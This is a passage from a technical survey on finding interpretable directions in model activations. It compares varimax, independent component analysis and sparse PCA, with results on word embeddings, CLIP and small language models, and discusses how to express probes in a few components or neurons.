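If κ is 9, an axis that contains one factor gets 9, an equal mixture of two gets 6, and an equal mixture of ten gets 3.6. The value falls toward 3 because mixing independent factors brings their sum closer to a Gaussian. Varimax therefore does best when each axis contains a single factor. If κ is exactly 3, as for Gaussian factors, the second term vanishes and every axis gets 3. No other criterion would help, because independent Gaussian factors look the same after every rotation. A theorem that goes back to Maxwell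 shows that no other distribution with independent coordinates has this property.

Sparse factors meet the condition on kurtosis automatically. Rohe and Zeng prove that a variable has a kurtosis above 3 if it equals zero more than five-sixths of the time (but not always) and its fourth moment is finite. Thurstone plotted pairs of rotated factors and looked for "radial streaks", in which most points lie near the origin or along one of two lines. Gaussian factors would produce a round cloud instead, so a researcher who looks for streaks is also checking whether the data can determine the rotation.

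The condition affects which data to use for fitting the rotation. A feature that is either present or absent, with probability p of being present, has a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3. This is 98 for a feature on 1% of inputs and about 8 for one on 10%, and it falls below 3 at about 21%. Researchers often train probes on sets where half the examples have the property, which gives the property a kurtosis of 1. Its term in the criterion then grows when the rotation spreads it over several axes. Other, heavier-tailed factors may still determine its axis, but it's safer to fit the rotation on ordinary text, where most properties are rare, and keep the balanced set for training the probe.

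### Varimax as independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the same departure from the Gaussian. It first whitens the data, replacing the original coordinates with uncorrelated ones with variance one. Principal component scores have this form after rescaling. Under Rohe and Zeng's assumptions, these rescaled scores are the centred, whitened factors turned by an unknown rotation. They carry no information about the factors' means or covariances, so the rotation has to be found from other features of the distribution. ICA looks for the rotation that makes the scores least Gaussian.

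ICA is varimax applied to scores if it measures non-Gaussianity by kurtosis and the factors have heavy tails. Bing, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* that the kurtosis version of FastICA, the most widely used ICA algorithm, closely resembles a solver for the varimax criterion. Many people run FastICA with log cosh in place of the fourth power. Log cosh grows only linearly for large scores, so a few extreme inputs have much less influence on the result.

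Extreme inputs cause problems for any method that looks for heavy tails, because a component active on three odd documents has very high kurtosis. Rohe and Zeng had this problem with a table of 300,000 New York Times articles and 102,660 words. They computed 50 principal components and discarded twelve that were dominated by a small number of articles. They kept the first eight of the rest, using a gap in the components' sizes as the cutoff, and rotated those again. Plots of the eight rotated components show clear streaks along the axes.

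### Many factors, weak tails and bad stopping points

The theorem assumes unlimited data, and the amount needed grows quickly with the number of factors, k. Han and Zhang show that, for a fixed kurtosis, varimax needs the number of inputs, n, to be larger than about k², up to logarithmic factors. Below that it fails almost surely as k grows, because it overfits. In the whitened space each input has a squared length of about k, so an axis that points straight at one input gets a fourth power of about k² from that input alone. A rotation can point half of its axes roughly at individual inputs, for a total of the order of k³. The true rotation's advantage is only of the order of nk, so the false rotation scores higher when n is small compared with k².

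k² is 100 for ten components and about 206 million for all 14,336 neurons of a Llama-3.1-8B layer. The number of inputs that Han and Zhang prove sufficient also grows as the tails get weaker, in proportion to 1/(κ − 3), or to its square if the kurtosis κ is close enough to 3. They leave open whether varimax needs that many.

Rohe and Zeng's result concerns the best rotation overall, which the algorithms used in practice can miss. Bing and colleagues study a version of the problem that finds one direction at a time, and show that an algorithm can stall at axes that mix two or more factors in equal parts. They say that no existing varimax algorithm is guaranteed to avoid such points. Their alternative finds one axis at a time, each from a different start, and makes the axes orthogonal only at the end. They prove that it recovers the factors if each start is close enough to a different factor.

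Independence is the hardest assumption to defend for text. Mentions of companies and mentions of money occur together far more often than chance would allow, while the scores that come out of whitening and rotation are uncorrelated by construction. If the true activations of two features are correlated, no rotation can return both of them exactly. Nor can it return more components than there are dimensions. (When features outnumber dimensions, even a criterion based on fourth powers can lose sight of them, for reasons that belong with superposition.)

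### Word embeddings

The first tests on learned representations used word embeddings, which assign each word one vector of a few hundred numbers. In *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability* (2017), Sungjoon Park, JinYeong Bak and Alice Oh rotated the axes so that individual dimensions matched human concepts, without hurting accuracy on later tasks, according to the summary in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). Their paper is also an early use of the word intrusion test on rotated embeddings. The tester takes the words with the highest scores on an axis, adds a word that doesn't belong, and checks how easy the intruder is to spot. For example, "hamster" stands out among "windows", "microsoft", "linux", "unix" and "os", but no intruder would stand out if the top words had nothing in common.

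In the same year, Zobnin's *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Zobnin scored an axis by whether similar words have similar values on it, multiplying each pair of words' values on the axis by the dot product of their full vectors and summing over all pairs. If W is the table of word vectors, the score of axis k is the k-th diagonal entry of WᵀWWᵀW. The scores of all the axes add up to the trace of that matrix, which rotation doesn't change, so making some axes more interpretable on this measure always makes others less so.

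This result depends on Zobnin's measure, which uses only WᵀW, the second moments of the embedding. Whitening removes exactly that information, so after whitening every axis of every rotation would get the same score, whatever the shape of the distribution along it. The measure therefore does not reflect the heavy tails that varimax and ICA are used to find, and the trace argument is not evidence against either method. Zobnin chose the rotation that puts as much of the total score as possible into the first few axes, which gives the principal components. In two models trained separately on the Russian Wikipedia, the leading principal components shared many more of their top words than the original coordinates did. Later components had nearly equal variances, and their directions were unstable.

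Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, compared several rotations of the same 300-dimensional whitened embeddings. Their version of the intrusion test, which needs no human judges, divides the distance between the intruder and the top five words by the average distance among those five. The ratio was 1.57 for ICA, 1.26 for varimax and 1.13 for PCA. Rotation doesn't change distances, so the ratios differ only because each rotation puts different words at the top of its axes.

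They also tested how few components a word needs. For each word they kept only the components with the largest absolute values, set the rest to zero, and tried to complete analogies such as the one between two capitals and their countries. An answer counted as correct if the right word was among the ten nearest. These are the averages over 14 kinds of analogy:

| Components kept per word | PCA | Varimax | ICA |
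|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 300 (all) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

With one component per word, ICA beat varimax on 11 of the 14 kinds and tied on two, where both scored zero. The widest gap was on the capitals of common countries, at 0.57 against 0.17. Varimax won only on currencies, 0.29 to 0.20, and kept a slight lead there with ten components. Such different results are a little odd for two methods with nearly the same aim. The fourth power's sensitivity to extreme words and a poor stopping point may each explain some of the gap, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

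The best reason to believe in the ICA axes is that they recur across languages and models. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on embeddings for seven languages, with 50,000 words each, and used translations only afterwards to match the axes. The English and Spanish axes for first names, for ships and the sea, and for plants matched well, while principal components did not. They found similar agreement between static word vectors and the language model BERT, and between several image models. With 300 dimensions, k² is 90,000, so 50,000 words is fewer than Han and Zhang's rule of thumb suggests. But axes that fit individual words by chance would be unlikely to match across languages, so the heavy tails here are probably strong enough to make up for the shortfall.

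### Varimax on CLIP

CLIP is an OpenAI model that maps images and captions into one space, placing pictures close to fitting descriptions. Zhao and colleagues, including Rohe, tested whether its image embeddings have preferred directions before trying to name any. They decomposed the table of embeddings, dropped the first component (which mostly reflects the mean), and computed the highest varimax value any rotation of the scores can reach. They then applied a separate random rotation to each image's row of scores, recomputed the value, and repeated this many times. The randomized copies keep the length of every row but lose any direction the images share. If the real value is far above the copies' values, the embeddings have structure that depends on the choice of axes. A second version of the test uses the average absolute excess kurtosis of the components.

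CLIP's embeddings of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, clearly passed both versions of the test. The controls failed, as they should. Images of pure noise gave p-values of 0.62 for kurtosis and 0.81 for varimax, and random numbers in place of the embeddings gave 0.55 and 0.60. Keeping the row lengths is a good choice, because a few unusually long rows would otherwise raise the kurtosis on every axis. A positive result rules out a structureless cloud of points, but it doesn't establish that the axes correspond to concepts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that structured noise could also produce a positive result.

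The algorithm itself has three steps.

1. Rescale the rows and columns of the embedding table so that outliers have less influence.
2. Compute the decomposition UDVᵀ with k components.
3. Find the rotation R that maximises the varimax criterion for UD, and return UDR as the images' scores and VR as the concept directions.

Multiplying the two outputs gives back UDVᵀ, so the rotation loses only what was already lost by keeping the first k components. Unlike ICA, the third step rotates UD instead of U. The columns of UD have unequal variances, and the criterion is higher when they stay unequal, because a Gaussian axis with variance σ² contributes 2σ⁴, and for a fixed total variance the sum of these terms is largest at the principal components. The rotation is therefore a compromise between finding heavy-tailed axes and keeping the original PCA axes.

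To name a concept, Zhao and colleagues look at the images that score highest on it, or project a pool of text descriptions onto it and take the best matches. They illustrate the method with two of the 50 concepts, one that they picked and one drawn at random, which is weak evidence about the other 48. The first shows butterflies feeding on flowers. The second shows screws, drumsticks and similar objects, while the unrotated component beside it mixes screws with knitwear.

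A more demanding test uses Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds are pictured against water and most landbirds against land. A classifier that relies on the background does badly on the exceptions. Zhao and colleagues decomposed 512-dimensional CLIP embeddings into 50 concepts, used text descriptions to find the concepts that tracked the background, and rebuilt the embeddings without them. They did the same for wildlife-camera images (iWildCam) and portraits of celebrities (CelebA). The table gives accuracies in per cent.

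| Embedding | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | iWildCam | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8 | 38.1 | 6.2 | 74.2 |
| Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | 85.5 | 39.0 | 3.8 | 74.9 |
| Rebuilt without spurious concepts | 89.6 | 60.7 | 18.8 | 75.1 |

The gain on Waterbirds came from removing particular concepts, and the middle row shows that it did not come from discarding small components. The labels were therefore good enough to act on. Zhao and colleagues compared only these three embeddings and did not test one with unrotated components removed, so we can't tell how much the rotation contributed. On CelebA the improvement is under one point.

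The names of all these concepts come from pictures and captions. The varimax step does not optimize the concept directions for sparsity, so each can have weight on all 512 coordinates of the embedding, and those coordinates are not neurons. This may not matter to someone who wants to know what a direction detects, but it would matter to someone looking for the responsible neurons.

### ICA on language models

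ICA had a poor reputation among people who study language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Huben, Cunningham and colleagues reported that directions from PCA and ICA were no more interpretable than neurons, while features from their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were clearly more interpretable. In *ICA Lens* (2026), Liu and Han attribute ICA's poor results to the earlier work's use of an off-the-shelf version of FastICA, which on language-model activations can run slowly, fail to converge in many layers, and return few or no usable components.

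Liu and Han fitted ICA separately to the residual stream after each layer of three small models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base). For each layer, they used activations at a million randomly chosen token positions. They changed the standard procedure in three ways.

1. They divide each activation vector by its length before centring and whitening, because a few tokens have enormous activations that would otherwise dominate the fit.
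2. Standard FastICA accepts a result only when every component has stopped moving. If that fails, Liu and Han accept a layer once 95% of the components have settled, and mark the others as unstable.
3. If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and start again, down to a minimum of 16.

On GPT-2 Small, FastICA on raw activations converged in 2 of the 12 layers by the strict standard. Normalising the activations raised that to 8, and the 95% rule raised it to 10. This supports the view that a naive run puts ICA at a disadvantage. It doesn't fully settle what went wrong in the 2023 comparison, which relied on automatic explanation scores, whereas Liu and Han relied mainly on human judgement.

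To see whether people could label the components, they drew 50 at random from the converged components of each model. An annotator looked at the highest-scoring examples for the stronger side of each component, proposed a label, and then wrote new prompts that should or should not activate it. Of the 150 components, 127 received a high-confidence label, 8 a medium-confidence label and 7 a low-confidence label, while 8 remained unclear. One component in GPT-2 responds to the word "after". It scored −22.4 on "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", and replacing the word with "when" changed the score to −1.0. Another responds to video-game language, scoring 21.5 on a sentence about saving an ability for a fight and 0.2 on a sentence of the same form about dinner guests.

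A second expert then tested the 127 confident labels with fresh prompts and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. This expert saw the first expert's labels before testing them, which makes agreement more likely. A bigger limitation is that the audit covered only ICA components. The same people didn't label SAE features, single coordinates or random directions in the same way, so we can't tell how much of the 85% is due to ICA rather than to a patient annotator with good tools.

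The fresh prompts also help with a worry about sample size. A million activations exceeds k² for GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions (k² is about 590,000), but falls short for Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions (k² is about 5.3 million). Han and Zhang's condition applies to varimax and hides unknown constants, so it's only a rough guide to FastICA with log cosh, but it raises the possibility that some of Gemma's components were fitted to single inputs. Such components should fail on new prompts, and few of the sampled ones did.

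Liu and Han also measured how much preceding text a component needs before it responds. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. The "after" component (excess kurtosis 298) needs only the word itself, while the video-game component (excess kurtosis 31) needs about three tokens. Because ICA selects for heavy tails, it may work best on words and short phrases. It may be worse at isolating properties that people often want to probe, such as whether a statement is true, because these depend on much longer stretches of text.

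Two tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs, measured whether the components are useful. Sparse probing ranks the components by how strongly they separate the examples of a class from the rest, then trains a classifier on only the top few. Averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs, which have far larger dictionaries. It consistently beat PCA and ITDA, a method of building a dictionary that needs little training. PCA and ICA start from the same activations, so ICA's advantage over PCA suggests that heavy tails are a better guide to useful directions than variance is. On one layer of Gemma, ICA also beat SAEs with deliberately small dictionaries.

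The second test, targeted probe perturbation, compared ICA only with the public SAEs. It trains a probe for each class, sets the components most associated with one class to zero, and checks whether that class's probe loses more accuracy than the others. ICA did better when the test removed a small or medium number of components, but SAEs matched or beat it when the test removed more. Liu and Han caution against relying too heavily on this test alone, because an audit of the benchmark found it sensitive to its settings. The evidence supports about as much as they claim, which is that ICA is useful as a low-compute first look at a model rather than as a replacement for SAEs.

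### Writing a probe in these components

Rewriting a probe in ICA components takes one dot product per component. Let y be an activation vector after division by its length and subtraction of the mean. The fit provides two vectors for every component. The reading vector rⱼ gives the component's score on an input, sⱼ = rⱼ · y. The writing vector qⱼ is the direction in which the activation moves when that score rises by one. If there are as many components as dimensions, then y = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + …, and a probe with weights w trained on the normalised activations has the score

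w · y + b = (w · q₁)s₁ + (w · q₂)s₂ + … + b.

The coefficient of component j is therefore cⱼ = w · qⱼ. If the probe was trained on activations at their original length, we also multiply by that length for each token and add a term for the mean.

The scores are uncorrelated and have a variance of one on the data used for the fit, so the variance of the probe's score is exactly c₁² + c₂² + …, and each component contributes its squared coefficient. Squared weights on neurons don't add up in this way, even after rescaling, unless the neurons are uncorrelated. Suppose a probe for financial text has a coefficient of 3 on a component labelled "finance", 1.5 on "company or organisation" and −1 on "water", and that the squares of its other coefficients add up to 1.75. The finance component then accounts for 64% of the variance in the probe's score, the company component for 16%, the water component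 for 7%, and the other components together for 13%.

The same coefficients explain individual scores. Liu and Han traced the word "bank" through a paragraph in which its last occurrence is in the phrase "a bank of earth". GPT-2's financial components were active on that token, because the preceding text described a bank with counters and vaults and "of earth" had not yet appeared. If a finance probe flagged the word, the list of components would show that the score reflected the text up to that point, and a person could decide that this isn't an error. A list could also expose a probe that works for the wrong reason, such as a truthfulness probe whose largest coefficient belongs to a component for citations.

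The list may still be long. ICA makes each component active on few inputs, but a probe can combine hundreds of components. The sparse-probing results are encouraging, but they come from training new classifiers on a few selected components, not from cutting down an existing probe. In layers where ICA converged only with fewer components than dimensions, part of the probe may also lie outside the components' span. Dividing the sum of the squared coefficients by the variance of the original probe's score shows how much is lost.

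The list also contains components rather than neurons, and Liu and Han's components come from the residual stream. Fitting ICA to an MLP's hidden activations instead would give each component a weight for every neuron, but the user would have to choose between the weights in the reading vector rⱼ and those in the writing vector qⱼ. The two are related by qⱼ = Σrⱼ, where Σ is the covariance of the activations used in the fit, so they differ as a filter and a pattern do, and their largest weights may be on different neurons. Both vectors will usually be dense, because the fit optimizes for sparse scores without penalizing the number of neurons.

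## How sparse PCA builds directions from few neurons

Unlike ICA, sparse PCA limits the number of neurons a component may use, and looks for the direction of largest variance within that limit. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations, the first sparse component is the vector v that solves

maximise vᵀCv, subject to ‖v‖ = 1 and at most s nonzero loadings.

Here vᵀCv is the variance of the scores Xv. Without the limit on nonzero loadings, the solution is the ordinary first principal component. In *Sparse PCA with Overlapping Supports*, Del Pia and Zhou (2026) state the problem for several components. The goal is to find orthogonal components that maximize the sum of their variances, with a separate limit on the nonzero loadings of each.

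### Why the exact problem is hard

Once the right s neurons are known, the direction is easy to compute, because it is the first principal component of their covariance matrix. Choosing the neurons is harder. There are about 10⁹² ways to pick thirty neurons from a Llama-3.1-8B layer, too many to check one by one. *NP-Hardness and Inapproximability of Sparse PCA* (2015) shows that the problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of neurons. Chan, Papailliopoulos and Rubinstein (2015), in *On the Worst-Case Approximability of Sparse PCA*, prove that even getting within some small fixed percentage of the maximum variance is NP-hard. If the small-set expansion hypothesis, a conjecture about graphs, is also true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of that maximum.

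These results concern worst-case covariance matrices, and those of real activations may be easier. Low rank in C helps, since the activations then vary in only a few independent directions. Del Pia and Zhou report that, for a fixed rank, algorithms can find a single component exactly in polynomial time. Finding two components that may share neurons is NP-hard even at rank two. The components must be at right angles, which is always true if they share no neurons. If they do share neurons, the products of their loadings on those neurons must sum to zero. The proof shows that arranging this can be as hard as splitting a list of whole numbers into two parts with equal sums.

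Del Pia and Zhou also give an algorithm that comes within any chosen fraction ε of the optimum, in polynomial time if the rank and number of components are fixed. But for ten components at rank ten, their bound on the running time contains 1/ε raised to a power above 1,000. In practice, people use faster methods that may miss the best solution.

### Penalties, relaxation and thresholding

An early method, SCoTLASS, replaces the limit on the number of nonzero loadings with a cap t on the sum of their absolute values. A unit vector with m equal loadings has an absolute sum of √m, so a cap of 5.5 allows about thirty equally weighted neurons. Each later component must also be at right angles to the earlier ones. The problem is still not convex, and Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2006), in *Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, found that solving it takes a lot of computation and that there is little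 guidance on how to choose t.

Their alternative turns PCA into regression. If one regresses the scores of a principal component on the original variables with a ridge penalty, the coefficients are proportional to the loadings. Adding a lasso penalty sets some of them to zero. The full method fits k components together by minimising

‖X − XBAᵀ‖² + λ Σⱼ‖βⱼ‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖βⱼ‖₁, subject to AᵀA = I,

where βⱼ is the j-th column of B and ‖βⱼ‖₁ is the sum of its absolute entries. The matrix B computes the scores, and A turns the scores back into activations. Only B has to be sparse. The algorithm alternates between the two.

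1. Start with the loadings of the first k principal components as A.
2. Hold A fixed, and find each βⱼ by a penalised regression of the scores Xαⱼ on X, where αⱼ is the j-th column of A.
3. Hold B fixed, compute the singular value decomposition XᵀXB = UDVᵀ, and set A to UVᵀ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, then rescale the columns of B to unit length.

Zou and colleagues compared the methods on a classic dataset of 13 measurements on each of 180 mine timbers. They also included simple thresholding, which sets the small loadings of the ordinary principal components to zero, at both levels of sparsity.

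| Method | Nonzero loadings in six components | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 78 | 86.9% |
| SCoTLASS | 47 | 69.3% |
| Simple thresholding | 47 | 80.2% |
| Regression method | 18 | 75.8% |
| Simple thresholding | 18 | 71.9% |

Simple thresholding does surprisingly well here, and it did even better on a dataset of 16,063 genes measured in 144 samples, the closest in width to an MLP layer. The first principal component explained 46% of the variance, and a sparse version with 2.5% of the genes still explained 40%. With equal numbers of genes, simple thresholding always explained slightly more variance than the regression method, and the two methods' selections differed in only about 2% of the genes.

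Thresholding can pick the wrong variables. In a constructed example, four variables measure one hidden factor, four measure a second, and two measure a third that is strongly correlated with the second. Thresholding the first component to four variables selected two from the second group and both from the third, while the regression method selected all four from the second group. Their explained variance differed by only about two percentage points. A similar mistake with neurons would barely change the explained variance but could easily mislead someone labeling the component.

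The regression method became popular without a proof that it works. In 2022, sixteen years after the method was published, Zhang, Yang and Xue wrote in *Theoretical Guarantees for Sparse Principal Component Analysis based on the Elastic Net* that its theoretical guarantees were still unknown, and set out to provide them.

Semidefinite relaxation avoids poor local solutions by enlarging the problem. It replaces v with the p × p matrix W = vvᵀ, where p is the number of neurons, so that the variance becomes the trace of CW, which is linear in W. For a unit vector v with at most s nonzero loadings, W has trace 1, no negative eigenvalues, rank one, and absolute entries that sum to at most s. Dropping the rank condition leaves a convex problem, and a solver can find its global optimum. This optimum is an upper bound on the variance of any direction with at most s neurons, although the matrix W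 that attains it may not correspond to a single direction. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse Principal Component Analysis via Rotation and Truncation*, put the number of operations on the order of p⁴√(log p), which is roughly 10¹⁷ for 14,336 neurons. A later method that first eliminates variables lowers the order to p³.

Iterative thresholding takes much less computation. The standard way to compute k leading components is to multiply k orthonormal columns by C, make the result orthonormal again, and repeat. *Sparse Principal Component Analysis and Iterative Thresholding* (Ma, 2013) adds a step after each multiplication that sets the small entries to zero. The proof that this recovers the right subspace assumes that the leading components are sparse and that the noise has the same variance in every coordinate, and either assumption may not hold for neurons.

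### Rotating before cutting

*A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Chen and Rohe, 2021) brings varimax's weaker assumption into sparse PCA, which is that only the subspace needs a sparse basis. The method starts from the ordinary principal components and maintains k columns of scores Z and k columns of loadings Y.

1. Compute XᵀZ and find an orthonormal basis for its columns.
2. Rotate the basis with varimax.
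3. Soft-threshold the rotated entries, which means moving each towards zero by the same amount and stopping at zero. Choose the amount so that the absolute loadings add up to a preset total γ, and use the result as the new Y.
4. Set Z to the orthonormal matrix closest to XY, and repeat from step 1.

The rotation loses no variance because it leaves the subspace unchanged. The thresholding that follows removes smaller entries than it would from dense components. In simulations with 16 components, the method explained nearly as much variance as PCA, while the regression method of Zou and colleagues explained less than half as much as PCA. But the simulated data favoured rotation, because Chen and Rohe generated them from sparse loadings and then mixed the components at random. The simulations therefore show how the method performs when a sparse basis exists, but give little evidence of how often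 one exists in practice.

Chen and Rohe also ran the method on the expression of 17,499 genes in 8,451 pancreas cells. That table is somewhat wider than a table of activations from one Llama-3.1-8B layer, which has 14,336 neurons. Computing nine components took about five minutes on one processor. Five of the nine consisted of a single gene, and one of those genes, SST, picks out the "delta" cells. Only about 11% of the entries in the gene table were nonzero, so a table of activations could take longer. Chen and Rohe also set γ unusually low to get so few genes per component. Their default is √(pk), which corresponds to about p/k equally weighted variables per component. With ten components for the Llama layer, that is more than 1,400 neurons each. To get about thirty, a researcher would have to lower γ from 379 to about 55.

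Hu and colleagues start from the same assumption but work only with the matrix V of ordinary loadings, not the data. They look for a sparse matrix Y and a rotation R such that V ≈ YR. Each round rotates V, sets the small entries of each column to zero, rescales the columns to unit length, and then finds the rotation that best aligns V with the result. The first round applies no rotation, so it is simple thresholding. Later rotations fit the sparse pattern that thresholding has already produced, so Chen and Rohe suspect that the outcome depends on the starting point.

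The method gives direct control over how far each axis moves. If the cut entries of a column hold a fraction q of its squared length, hard thresholding turns the column by an angle θ with sin²θ = q. For q = 5%, the angle is about 13 degrees. With k components, the bound that Hu and colleagues derive guarantees a share cos²θ − √(k − 1) sin 2θ of the variance that PCA explains. For ten components and q = 5%, this is 0.95 − 1.31, which is negative, so the bound does not support their conclusion that such a cut guarantees about 95% of that variance. The real loss may well be small, but one has to measure it.

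SIMPCA (Merola, 2019) rotates the components with varimax, selects a few variables for each, and regresses the rotated component's scores on those variables. The regression recomputes the coefficients, whereas thresholding keeps the old ones, which were right only when all the other variables were included. Merola tested SIMPCA on 74 indicators of freedom in 162 countries. Three indicators chosen by forward selection, which adds at each step the variable that improves the fit most, explained 97% as much variance as the first rotated component. Simple thresholding reached 90% with four indicators and 98% with six. Thresholding keeps the variables with the largest loadings, which tend to be highly correlated with one another, so the second or third adds little to the first.

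SIMPCA needs a few variables that together predict the component's scores. Whether they exist depends on the correlations in the data, and the basis doesn't have to be sparse. Suppose 1,000 neurons carry almost the same signal and a component weights them equally. No rotation or cut will produce a sparse axis close to this component, but a single neuron predicts its scores almost perfectly. That neuron is a poor substitute for the other 999 on any input where they behave differently.

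### What the zeros cost

Ordinary principal components have orthogonal loadings and uncorrelated scores. Zou and colleagues point out that no other components have both properties, so any sparse alternative lacks at least one. Varimax generally makes the scores correlated, and thresholding then leaves the loadings no longer orthogonal. If a hard threshold removes 5% of the squared length of each of two orthogonal axes, the bound of Hu and colleagues allows a cosine of up to 0.44 between the thresholded axes.

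A small example shows why this matters. Take two sparse axes that share a neuron, p₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and p₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.36. An activation equal to p₁ has a score of 1 on the first axis and 0.36 on the second, although it contains nothing of p₂. Adding the axes back together with these scores gives (0.8, 0.816, 0.288), which overshoots the activation on two of the three neurons. Camacho, Smilde and colleagues (2019), in *All Sparse PCA Models Are Wrong, But Some Are Useful*, correct the scores with the formula

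T = XP(PᵀP)⁻¹,

where the columns of P are the sparse axes. The corrected scores in the example are 1 and 0. But the corrected score on the first axis is (s₁ − 0.36s₂)/0.87, where s₁ and s₂ are the uncorrected scores, so it depends on all three neurons. The short list of neurons for p₁ tells us how to write the component into the activations, and no longer fully describes how to read it from them.

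The same overlap makes it easy to count variance twice. Camacho and colleagues ran the regression method on noise-free data built from three overlapping components, then added the captured and leftover variance, which should sum to 1.

| Measure of captured variance | With standard scores | With corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared scores | 1.77 | 0.86 |
| Adjusted formula of Zou and colleagues | 1.27 | 0.82 |
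| Squared size of the rebuilt data | 2.55 | 1.00 |

The adjusted formula removes from each score the part that earlier scores predict, then adds up the variances. The percentages for the mine timbers come from this formula, so they are better for ranking the methods roughly than as exact shares. In general, only the squared size of the rebuilt data, computed from corrected scores, gives the right total. Chen and Rohe use this squared size in their simulations, following Shen and Huang's *Sparse principal component analysis via regularized low rank matrix approximation* (2007).

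### Running it on activations

Searches of arXiv in December 2026 found no study that applies sparse PCA to neural-network activations or tests it on probe directions in language models. The searches did not cover the wider web. Liu and Han report that ordinary PCA has been the main classical baseline in earlier SAEBench comparisons. Still, sparse PCA's objective determines much of what the method would do to a probe.

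The sparse PCA objective does not include the probed property, which affects the result only through the variance it causes. Suppose ten neurons are each one unit more active when a property is present, and within each class they vary independently with a variance of one. On a balanced dataset, the direction that weights them equally has a variance of 3.5, of which 2.5 comes from the property. If ten other neurons also have a variance of one, with correlations of 0.5 between them, their shared direction has a variance of 5.5, and sparse PCA with a limit of ten neurons will select it instead, whatever those neurons respond to. On ordinary text where the property appears in 1% of inputs, its contribution drops from 2.5 to 0.1, which makes it harder for a variance-based method to find, although rarity makes a feature easier for ICA to find.

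The result also depends heavily on the scale of each neuron. With s = 1, sparse PCA returns the neuron with the highest variance. It also favors a single neuron with a variance of 100 over ten perfectly correlated neurons with a variance of one each, because the variance along their shared direction is only 10. Ma's algorithm has a similar bias because it starts from only the high-variance coordinates.

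The scale of a neuron in Llama's MLP is partly arbitrary, so a researcher has to choose one. The activation of neuron i scales with its second weight vector uᵢ, so doubling uᵢ and halving the output direction dᵢ quadruples the neuron's variance without changing the model's function. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation, which Zou and colleagues recommend when variables have different scales, makes sparse PCA search for groups of correlated neurons. It also gives a neuron that rarely fires as much weight as any other. Multiplying each activation by the length of dᵢ instead measures how far the neuron moves the residual stream, and the arbitrary factor cancels. This seems better suited to studying what the model does with its neurons, but it may still favour neurons unrelated to the probe.

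### One difference of means

To bring in the labels, one can replace C with the between-class matrix, which contains only the variance due to the difference between the class averages. With two classes and δ = μ₁ − μ₀, this matrix is δδᵀ times a constant that depends on the class sizes. Sparse PCA then maximises

vᵀδδᵀv = (v · δ)².

For a set S of s neurons, let δ_S be the vector δ with all entries outside S set to zero. A unit vector v that uses only these neurons has v · δ = v · δ_S, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (v · δ)² is at most ‖δ_S‖², with equality when v = δ_S/‖δ_S‖. The best S maximizes ‖δ_S‖², the sum of the squared entries of δ in S, so it consists of the s neurons with the largest absolute differences.

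In the rank-one case, sparse PCA therefore reduces to keeping the s entries of δ that are largest in absolute value and rescaling them. This avoids the hardness of the general problem, because a sort is enough to find the best set of entries. If a lasso penalty replaces the limit s, the solution is the soft-thresholded δ, which also shrinks the entries it keeps. The same argument applies to the weights w of a logistic probe, with wwᵀ as the matrix.

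The share of squared length that survives is

(δ²₍₁₎ + … + δ²₍ₛ₎) / (δ₁² + … + δₚ²),

where δ₍₁₎ is the entry with the largest absolute value, δ₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. It equals the squared cosine between the short direction and the full one.

A short direction can be close to the true difference even when it keeps a low share of the estimated direction's squared length. In the earlier example with ten real differences of one unit and 1,000 examples per class, the ten largest entries hold only about 26% of the squared length, because the rest is mostly sampling error. The short direction has a cosine above 0.99 with the true difference, compared with 0.51 for the full estimate. This example doesn't show how much accuracy real probes lose when they are cut.

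### Several directions at once

With several probes, the matrix becomes the sum δ₁δ₁ᵀ + δ₂δ₂ᵀ + …, where each δⱼ is now a whole direction, and sparse PCA can find sparse axes that truncating each direction separately misses. For example, the earlier sparse axes a = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and b = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) have the dense mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Truncating each mixture to two neurons keeps neurons 1 and 4 both times, which combines one neuron from each axis and retains 64% of the squared length. Sparse PCA on both mixtures together, with a limit of two neurons per axis, returns a and b, which hold all the squared length of both mixtures.

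This success depends on the lengths of the probes. If the first mixture is twice as long as the second, the axis a scores 2.5 on the objective, but an equal mixture of neurons 1 and 4 scores 2.56, so sparse PCA returns the mixed pair. Rescaling every probe to unit length fixes this case, but many unit-length probes that point in similar directions would cause the same problem. Varimax avoids it by starting from an orthonormal basis, which gives every direction in the subspace equal weight. So for a set of probes, rotating and then thresholding seems safer than maximising variance directly.

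Truncating a probe to its largest entries preserves at least as much of its squared length as any combination of sparse components that uses the same number of neurons in total. Joint methods such as sparse PCA help when many probes share components, because they can leave fewer lists of neurons to label. In the earlier example, 200 probes mix the same ten groups of neurons. Truncating each probe to thirty neurons produces 200 lists, most of which draw on several groups. If sparse PCA recovers the groups, a person has only ten lists to label.

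## Cutting a single probe down to a few neurons

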